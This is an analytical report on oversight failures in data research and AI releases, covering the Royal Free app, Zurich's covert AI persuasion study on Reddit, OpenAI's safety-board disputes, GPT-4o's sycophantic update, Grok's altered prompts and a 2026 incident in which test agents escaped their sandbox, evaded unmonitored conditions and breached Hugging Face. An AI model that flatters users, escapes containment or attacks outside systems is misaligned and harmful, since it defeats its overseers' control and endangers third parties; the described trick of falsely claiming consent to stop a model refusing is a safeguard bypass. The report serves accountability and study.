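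The hospital authorised the transfer on its patients' behalf. It regarded the transfer as direct care, for which British clinicians can normally share records without asking each patient. Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, who advised the health service on confidentiality, disagreed because the purpose of the transfer was to test the app. The distinction mattered because researchers normally need outside approval to use identifiable records without consent. The hospital had a point, since it intended its doctors to use Streams on the wards and was not collecting data for a scientific paper. But the app was still being tested and was not yet used to treat the people in those 1.6 million records, many of whom had presumably come to the hospital for something unrelated to their kidneys.

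In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act. Among other failings, the hospital had not adequately told patients it would use their data in the test, according to the press release in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017). The ruling depended largely on the continued testing of the app after the transfer, according to press reports collected in NHFT Libraries Daily Health News' *Royal Free breached UK data law* (2017). The ruling comes close to settling the dispute over care and research against the hospital, although it concerned data protection rather than research ethics.

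The hospital signed an undertaking to change its practices but paid no fine, and Streams could keep using the data. In *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, the law firm A&O Shearman doubts that a fine was possible, because the Commissioner would have had to show that the failure was likely to cause substantial damage or distress. According to IAPP's *UK ICO rules NHS AI deal violates data protection law*, an independent review found that DeepMind had not broken the law because it was a "processor", which handles data on someone else's instructions, and not a "controller", which decides what the data are for. The hospital therefore had to answer for what patients knew, although the product being tested was DeepMind's.

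### Invented people on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there and counted the deltas. Their paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the experiment. In the generic version, the AI models received only the post. The second version used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In the personalised version, the researchers first used a separate model to guess the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

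404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* that some of the accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter or a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Moderators later released the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, found that 43% of the 1,532 they analysed claimed some identity in the first person. They used a language model to label the comments and checked a sample of 100. The 43% includes ordinary claims about a job or nationality as well as invented traumas.

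The university's ethics committee had reviewed a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse". One of the project's four studies was to use chatbots in online forums, a university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025). The committee considered this study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice was not legally binding. The researchers broke the forum's ban on AI-written comments and did not inform the people they argued with. They nevertheless wrote that the committee had approved the study, which is at best incomplete.

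According to Notebookcheck, the moderators also said that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without its approval. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, from the University of Melbourne, presents a similar account as fact. The project description from the researchers' university fits the accusation but does not show whether the application mentioned personalisation.

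The researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, and that it therefore did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. They presumably did this to keep the model from refusing the task, which would mean they had thought about consent and chosen to invent it.

Personalisation made almost no measurable difference, so the researchers could have reported almost the same headline result without the profiling. Personalised replies earned deltas, which users award when a reply changes their view, 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, each with a margin of error of several percentage points. Ordinary human comments earned them 3% of the time.

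The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, which issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but called the risks "minimal". The university told them that blocking publication was outside its power and would be disproportionate, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April, and Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, then announced "formal legal demands". Within days the university said that the researchers had decided not to publish and that it would investigate. It also said that its ethics committee planned to adopt a stricter procedure and consult online communities before experiments.

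The local data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, told Swissinfo that she did not yet know whether the university or individual researchers had conducted the study. She had to find out before she could decide whom to investigate. The university had already said that the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project, which left it unclear what the committee was responsible for.

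### Low risk, public benefit and the cost of asking

Research on people without their consent can sometimes be justified. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, sets out the usual conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risks should be no greater than those of daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge gained should justify doing without consent. Participants should be told about the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. For research in a community, Hurst would also require permission from whoever is in charge of it, which on Reddit meant the moderators.

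The Zurich researchers defended the risks by saying they had read every comment before it appeared to make sure it was harmless. This means a person saw and approved the false claims about rape and trauma counselling. Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category. In fairness to the committee, she admits that as a reviewer she might not have foreseen such characters.

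The forum was also at risk. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not debating bots. A reviewer who considered only the danger to each person could easily miss this risk. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines may need to cover harm to communities, because existing ones focus on individual consent.

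Public benefit is a stronger argument, but the importance of a question is a reason to ask for permission, and reviewers exist partly because people tend to overrate the importance of their own work. If AI can change people's minds in real debates without their noticing, governments and websites need to know, and the Zurich researchers wrote that the topic's importance made their study crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules". In the Royal Free case, the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, acknowledged the huge potential of using data to improve care. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research wants more public-interest experiments, but its *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) objected to the secret impersonation in the Zurich study. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reported that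 the moderators rejected the idea that a study's novelty excused it.

The researchers also said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They criticised earlier experiments for relying on paid participants who knew someone was observing them. Other researchers have nevertheless obtained consent while withholding some details. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants in four experiments agreed to take part in conversations but did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a similar study in which the researchers told participants afterwards whether a person or an AI had tried to persuade them. Its main experiment took place on 10 February 2025, while the Zurich accounts were still active on Reddit.

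These studies cannot fully reproduce an argument that someone starts on their own initiative, so the Zurich researchers would have lost something by using their method. But asking the moderators would not have alerted the posters. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. They might well have refused this request, given the forum's rules, but that risk was a poor reason not to ask. A refusal would have stopped the study without spoiling any data.

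The argument about spoiled results is weaker still in the other cases. Facebook could have told its users after the week ended, when telling them could no longer change what they had written. At the Royal Free, patients' blood test results would have been the same whether or not they knew about the app. Asking 1.6 million people individually would have been a large task, but the Commissioner objected that the hospital had not adequately informed them.

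### Companies outside the rules

In the United States, a company that pays for its own research can run experiments on its users that a university would have to send to an IRB. Cornell's decision not to review the Facebook study gave two of its own researchers the same freedom. Cornell's IRB would have reviewed the study if it had covered all research that the university's staff and students helped to design.

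Extending IRB review to companies would have drawbacks. Facebook constantly tests changes to its News Feed, and a committee could hardly examine them all. Publishing this test in a journal also drew criticism to the company, so stricter rules for published research alone would encourage companies to keep their results private. A narrower rule might cover experiments meant to change people's mood, health or beliefs, regardless of who runs them or whether the results are published. It would clearly cover the Facebook study, but it might also cover many advertising tests.

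Laws that cover an activity, whatever it is called and whoever carries it out, are harder to avoid. The Royal Free had to obey data protection law whether Streams was care or research, and after 2014 California required any company to report self-driving incidents. But the Information Commissioner examined how the hospital had handled data, and California's reporting duty applied only after something had gone wrong, so neither was a check beforehand on whether a test was safe enough to go ahead.

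Universities do not always treat people better than companies do. OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview, and the moderators viewed this more favourably than the University of Zurich study because it did not experiment on anyone without consent. OpenAI's test was less realistic, though, because no one in the copied debates could reply to the models.

### Changes after approval

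The Zurich committee only gave advice, so it had much less power than an American IRB to insist on seeing a new design. If the moderators are right about the switch to personalised arguments, the researchers ran a different design from the one the committee had assessed.

The researchers had described the new design in a preregistration, a plan that scientists record before collecting data so that they cannot quietly change their aims later. It included instructions for the AI to use personal information to write more persuasive arguments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. A committee that asked for this plan before the first comment appeared could have compared it with the application in an afternoon, though it would have missed any change that the researchers did not write down.

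Levandowski changed a few settings in a car's software, which a committee reading plans would never have discovered. Google would have needed a control in the software, such as requiring a second person's approval to lift a route restriction. This would have slowed the engineers a little, but Taylor, or whoever was covering for him, would have known about the forbidden routes before the cars drove on them.

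## Testimony and documents on release decisions at AI companies

Levandowski could lift Google's route restrictions by himself. OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a firmer control for their most capable AI models. In an October 2023 paper for the British government's AI summit, OpenAI explained that the Deployment Safety Board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability level, such as GPT-4. By then Microsoft had already tested GPT-4 on the public without that approval.

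Outsiders know an unusual amount about the DSB because of a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, xAI, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in 2024. Former executives and directors testified at the trial in spring 2026. For releases that did not come up in court, the evidence is usually a company's account of its own mistake or what unnamed employees told a newspaper.

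### Microsoft's test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India, months before OpenAI released the model to the public in March 2023. The test became known in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had not waited for approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). He had heard this from others at the company. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early GPT-4, and that the DSB had approved the test only afterwards. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, cited the test and Microsoft's reversal in a letter to Altman as a sign that OpenAI's leaders put profits before safety.

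Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but Microsoft had every reason to deny it and in the end did not, so the skipped review is one of the best-established facts about any release decision in these years. The reason for it is much less clear. Commercial pressure is plausible, since Microsoft badly wanted to win search users from Google and launched a Bing chatbot based on GPT-4 in February 2023. The Bing team may also have considered the test routine, since search companies often run small tests on their users. Microsoft did not say in its statement who had ordered the test or whether they knew that they needed the DSB's approval.

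Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified at the trial that the test was low-risk but set a bad precedent. She was probably right about the risk, because few people took part and the model was limited by later standards. The test may still have produced a warning. In November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Bing chatbot called Sydney had been rude and had said that reporting it was useless. This chatbot may have run on an older model, because Microsoft had been testing versions of Sydney in India since late 2020. Three months later, the public version of Bing insulted and threatened some of its users. A reviewer who had asked for the results from India could have anticipated this behaviour, although nobody can say whether the DSB would have delayed the launch.

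Microsoft had skipped the review, and OpenAI's management failed to tell OpenAI's directors, who sat on a separate board responsible for overseeing the whole company. The directors did not hear about the missing approval from Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Hagey wrote that one of them learned of it from an employee in a hallway while leaving a six-hour board meeting.

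### Three features and one approval

At a board meeting in December 2022, Altman reportedly told the directors that the DSB had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, asked for the papers and found that the DSB had approved only one.

This is a case of misreporting, and it does not show that anyone skipped a review, since the other two features could still have gone to the DSB before their release. Altman may also have carelessly mistaken one approval for three, much as Ullrich mistook a provisional approval for a final one. Toner did not find such explanations convincing for long. In an interview reported by Fortune (2024), she said that Altman could always give an innocent-sounding reason why something was no big deal or had been misinterpreted, and that this was why the directors took so long to act.

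The directors were badly placed to check what they were told. According to the Daily Journal, Toner testified that they learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media, and that she was used to the board not being informed. ChatGPT ran on an older model than GPT-4, and OpenAI presented it as a modest research preview, so its managers may not have thought the launch worth reporting to the board. The launch may still have had a safety review, but the directors had no chance to object to the release beforehand.

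A volunteer tester also had the impression that the directors knew little. In Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz recalls joining GPT-4's "red team", which tried to make the model misbehave before its release. Worried by how little control OpenAI seemed to have over the model, he went to a director, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it. OpenAI then removed Labenz from the red team, saying he had shared confidential information. He saw only part of OpenAI's testing and admits he was confused at the time about how the company judged the model. Still, a director who had not tried GPT-4 would have had to rely on Altman's account of the DSB's view of it.

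The DSB's work may also have been rough. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Toner, in her deposition, compared building AI models to alchemy and described the DSB's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If she is right, DSB approval in 2022 was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, even for the feature that received it.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers' opinion

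OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4 with more recent knowledge, at its first developer conference on 6 November 2023. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, later testified that Sam Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had included the episode in a 52-page memo to the independent directors that autumn, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason was Jason Kwon, a senior lawyer at the company. Sutskever, who wanted the directors to dismiss Altman, sent the memo by a form of disappearing email. They dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him within a week.

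When lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, he was much less certain about GPT-4 Turbo than he had been. He testified that the screenshots in that section of the memo had all come from Murati and that he had not talked to Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to, though he had believed at the time that he knew. He also could not recall the directors discussing whether to interview the people named in the memo, whereas Harvard and NIH had questioned Charles Thomas's staff.

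Murati's testimony is better evidence than Sutskever's memo because she was describing a conversation she took part in. It supports the claim that Altman gave her false information about the lawyers' opinion, but it does not establish that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without review. She may have prevented that by checking.

Musk's lawyers combined the two claims. Their lead counsel, Steven Molo, asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. This view is sensible and fits Campbell's point about precedents. But Schizer was a paid expert on nonprofit governance and was not there to establish whether the assumption was true.

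It was debatable whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a new approval. If the DSB reviewed models above a capability threshold, OpenAI could have argued that its review of GPT-4 had already dealt with the risks. It could also have treated GPT-4 Turbo as a new case because the model had newer knowledge and could process much longer documents. Altman was entitled to take the first view and put it to the lawyers. But if he reported an answer they had not given, he would have ended the discussion before anyone decided whether the model needed approval.

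OpenAI had announced the date of the conference two months earlier and needed something to show there. Such a deadline gives managers a commercial reason to want to skip a review. In their testimony, neither Murati nor Sutskever connected the date to what Altman told Murati, so the motive remains an inference.

### What the trial settled

Musk's case was more about money and control than safety reviews. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business, and that Microsoft had helped them. He presented himself in his testimony as a defender of AI safety, while OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had been content with a for-profit OpenAI when he expected to control it (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). The DSB's history came up because it was relevant to whether Altman had kept his directors informed.

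On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reported that the claim against Microsoft failed on the same ground and that a separate antitrust question remained open. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk said he would appeal.

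The verdict therefore leaves open whether Altman misled anyone over a safety review, and nearly every witness had something at stake. Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman and left the board when he returned. Murati runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Sutskever also has his own company, but when he testified he still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. He had less to gain than the others from damaging OpenAI, but his admissions about the memo were still awkward for Musk's side.

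The accounts do agree that Altman's colleagues questioned his honesty. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Murati complained that he said one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Former directors said they had removed him over concerns about his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

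Some of this agreement comes from shared sources, so four accounts of the three features probably rest on only one or two witnesses. Sutskever took most of his screenshots from Murati, and the directors relied on Sutskever. Journalists then drew on the same few people and documents. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz used memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei for their April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman. Amodei, who went on to lead Anthropic, a competitor, had left OpenAI by the end of 2020, so he could not have witnessed the disputes over GPT-4. Two campaign groups published a collection called the OpenAI Files in 2025, but Fortune (2025) noted that much of it had already appeared in the press.

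Altman denied the larger accusation, that he had stolen a charity. He told the court that he found the idea hard even to grasp, and that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that when Molo asked him about statements by Murati and other former colleagues, he repeatedly answered that he had not seen their testimony. Asked whether he was an honest person, he said "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes after a further question.

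OpenAI had given a fuller reply two years before. After Altman's return, it hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, repeated this when Toner went public. The summary does not really contradict her, because someone can lose trust in a chief executive for misreporting safety approvals without believing that the products are dangerous. But OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot see how WilmerHale assessed the DSB papers.

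Microsoft's lawyers made a simpler argument at the trial. Lopatto noticed that whenever they questioned a witness, they asked some version of "And Microsoft wasn't there?" This was a fair point about most of the disputes inside OpenAI, but it does not apply to the test in India, which Microsoft ran.

### GPT-4o and its week of testing

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that could handle speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. It was the first major release under the company's new safety framework, and the Safety Advisory Group's process was only a few months old. In July 2024, three people familiar with the work told The Washington Post that leaders had set the launch date in advance and that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests. One of them said OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

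A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the same newspaper that they took place in one week. The team member thought a week was enough but conceded that the schedule had been squeezed and that the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful. She added that it had held back some of the model's audio and video features for further safety work.

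OpenAI also had what it called a "fallback plan". Its value depends on whether the leaders would have used it. A party invitation is weak evidence that they would not have, since OpenAI could have cancelled the party. The delay to the audio features suggests that safety concerns could change at least part of the release.

The Wall Street Journal published a more damaging account in September 2024. According to its sources, safety staff worked up to twenty hours a day and had no time to check their results, and an analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. In the system card, which reported the model's test results that August, OpenAI rated GPT-4o as a "medium" risk for persuasion, a rating that allowed release under the framework. The sources and the system card might be describing different analyses. Either way, a tired team with incomplete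 data would have had trouble telling whether a model was just under or just over a threshold.

The evidence for a commercial motive is stronger here than in the DSB cases. OpenAI presented GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference, and the newspaper's sources said that executives wanted to get in first. The dates are public, but the sources for the motive are anonymous. In 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide alleged the same motive in a lawsuit against OpenAI, claiming that the company had cut months of planned testing to a week to beat Google. Their claim adds little to the evidence until they produce documents to support it.

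### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT praise almost anything users told it. The company withdrew the update within days and published an unusually frank explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

The cause lay in the reinforcement learning, where OpenAI had added a new reward for this update based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

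Before this release, OpenAI ran automated tests, checked for serious dangers, and let a small number of users try the new version alongside the old one. Experienced staff also talked to the model to see how it behaved. The automated test results looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some of the experienced staff said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". None of them named flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it at this stage, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time.

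OpenAI chose to rely on the figures despite the testers' unease, and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and staff changed the model's instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI wrote that the launch had been "the wrong call". It acknowledged that the model could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions, which matters when people ask a chatbot for personal advice.

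OpenAI released the update despite the testers' objection, though nobody skipped or misreported a review and there is no sign that the testers ran out of time. Their objection was vague, and a company that held back every update that felt slightly off to someone would release very little. But OpenAI presumably asked experienced people to talk to the model because they might notice what the tests could not measure, and it then did not let their impressions stop the launch. The company promised to start treating problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a release, even without clean measurements and even if users liked the new version.

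OpenAI did not mention revenue or competitors in its explanation. In November 2025, The New York Times reported, from interviews with current and former employees, that users in the trial had been more likely to return to ChatGPT each day with the new version, and that this had counted in its favour. A company that sells subscriptions has a commercial reason to want more daily use. The employees' account is therefore some evidence of commercial pressure, but people who sincerely wanted to make a helpful product would also have been pleased to see users return. Such pressure can enter through the choice of what to measure, even if no manager is impatient for a release.

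### Grok's changed instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, follows a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions the model receives before each conversation. Changing the prompt takes minutes and doesn't require retraining the model, but it can alter what millions of people read. It is therefore a kind of release decision, though few people would think of it as one.

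In February 2025 users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that the company had reversed it once users pointed it out. He said the employee was a newcomer from OpenAI and blamed the change on their not having absorbed xAI's culture yet.

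On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling people on the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI, which makes Grok, announced the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, telling it to give a specific answer on a political topic. The person had bypassed xAI's existing review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its prompts, have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.

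xAI admitted that review was skipped in both episodes. A company has an interest in calling an embarrassing change unauthorised, because this blames one employee rather than management. xAI did not name the person responsible for the May change or publish its investigation. Musk had made claims about violence against white farmers in South Africa, which led many people to suspect that the change came from him or from someone trying to please him, but there is no public proof of either. Nothing in xAI's statements suggests commercial pressure, and it is hard to see how the company would have made money by answering a question about baseball with comments about South Africa.

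xAI had promised stricter review, but a worse failure followed in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and traced the behaviour to an update that was active for sixteen hours and contained old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. This time the company did not claim that anyone had evaded its procedures. Either its reviewers knew what the update contained and let it through, or it passed without their noticing.

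### The chatbot Google would not release

Google refused to release a chatbot, and the researchers who built it left and released one through their own company. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer had built Meena, later renamed LaMDA, which could hold a conversation on almost any subject. They wanted to give outside researchers access to it, add it to Google's voice assistant and show it to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that executives repeatedly turned them down, at least once because the program did not meet the company's AI safety and fairness standards. In 2021 the two men left Google and founded Character.AI, although Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had asked them to stay. In September 2022 the new company opened a service on which anyone could talk to invented characters.

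De Freitas and Shazeer broke no rule by launching Character.AI. Google had refused permission to release its model, and they left that model behind and built another. Google's review worked as intended but applied only inside the company, so Character.AI's launch needed approval only from people who already wanted it.

Google's caution may have had as much to do with its reputation as with public safety. Shazeer later said that large companies faced too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun. If that was the real reason, Google's refusal is weak evidence that the chatbot was dangerous, and the founders could reasonably feel that they were escaping bureaucracy. They expressed their impatience in interviews, and it seems to have come at least as much from wanting to get the technology into people's hands as from wanting money. Investors soon funded the company, valuing it at $1 billion in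 March 2023.

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google, and the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle without a trial. There is no evidence that Google's reviewers had this danger in mind when they objected to LaMDA, so his death does not prove that they were right. But a larger company would probably have faced questions about teenagers sooner, if only from its lawyers. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, more than three years after it launched.

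Leaving Google did Character.AI's founders no lasting harm there. In August 2024 Google hired them back as part of a deal, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, that also gave it a licence to the startup's technology. Other researchers whose projects fail a review may conclude that they too can leave without losing the chance to return.

ChatGPT's success alarmed Google's managers, and in March 2023 the company released Bard, a chatbot based on its LaMDA language model. The New York Times reported the following month that two of Google's reviewers had recommended against the release because they believed the chatbot made false and dangerous statements. Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for such reviews, removed their recommendation from the document before it went to senior managers. She told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the list. She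 also said that because Bard was an experiment, it was not the reviewers' place to say whether it should be released.

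## The 2026 record on testing and internal use

Google's reviewers had a chance to object to Bard because its release was pending, but the most serious AI incident of 2026 happened during testing, before any release decision. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. AI agents in the tests escaped their sealed-off environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, and it announced this the next day.

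Nobody has shown that the staff who ran the tests lacked permission. The people responsible may still have been negligent or hasty. Whether the tests were authorised affects the remedy, because requiring managers to approve every test does little good if they had approved these.

### Tests without monitoring

In its August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls the tests routine. Staff ran the models without the filters that block dangerous requests in OpenAI's public products. They had a sound reason, since the filters would have hidden what the models could do.

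OpenAI could have monitored these tests without spoiling the measurements, because monitoring need not block anything. It already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI now requires monitoring for tests of this kind. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident.

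OpenAI does not name anyone who approved these conditions. It mentions the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee in connection with the repairs, but does not say that either had looked at the tests beforehand. The model that carried out most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The *Preparedness Framework* covers such models only in some cases, so the tests may not have broken any written rule.

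### The signs that staff noticed

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to the hacking tests. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the tests. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and rebuilt it with fixes. The tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

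The leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although colleagues had seen it in use six weeks earlier. This looks more like negligence than haste, because passing on the information would have taken very little time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and admitted fault only in the summary it published the same day, where it wrote that they "should have".

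When a test of hacking skills set off a hacking alarm in June, the staff on call understandably took it as a sign that the test was working. OpenAI later adopted a rule that would make this mistake harder to repeat. Responders are now expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. In August, OpenAI was still clarifying who could approve a restart.

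### The emails about the release date

The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives by email, months before the attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the report, reprinted by DT Next, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

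Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and had slowed some development. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. He did not dispute the emails in the remarks the newspaper printed.

This is the clearest evidence in the 2026 record that commercial pressure affected testing. The reporters had seen the messages themselves rather than relying on anyone's memory. These employees were worried about the conditions of the tests, whereas the argument over OpenAI's one-week testing of GPT-4o was about whether the team had enough time. If the newspaper summarised the answer fairly, the executives knew of the concern and chose speed. That would be haste by people with the authority to decide. It would be a management override only if the employees had been acting as reviewers or a rule had required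 the monitoring, and there is no evidence of either.

The emails do not establish that the release schedule caused the July attack. The prototype behind most of the attack had no release date to meet, though a rushed schedule for other models could still explain why nobody had improved the monitoring that all the tests shared. The New York Times paraphrased the executives' answer to the emails and did not name them. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, but this does not identify who answered the emails. The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

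In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the critic Gary Marcus (2026) called for OpenAI's management to be replaced.

Similar complaints surfaced in November. Five people told Reuters that staff had taken security concerns to OpenAI's executives and board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. They also said researchers often changed internal testing tools without a thorough security check of each change. OpenAI replied that it regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* adds that some employees thought management cared more about competing with Google and Anthropic than about protecting the company's technology. Most of these complaints concerned the theft of secrets, so they only modestly support the claim that competition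 made the tests unsafe.

California sued OpenAI in the same month, accusing the company of knowingly testing risky models in an insecure environment, ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its safeguards, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays an NBC News report. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, and that it had made only 27 of them public. California still has to prove its case. Its accusation that OpenAI acted knowingly goes beyond negligence, so the emails about monitoring could matter a great deal in court.

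### What the outside investigators could ask

OpenAI invited three researchers from two nonprofits to investigate the July incident. Two came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had first offered two days, then invited them back twice when they raised questions about the data.

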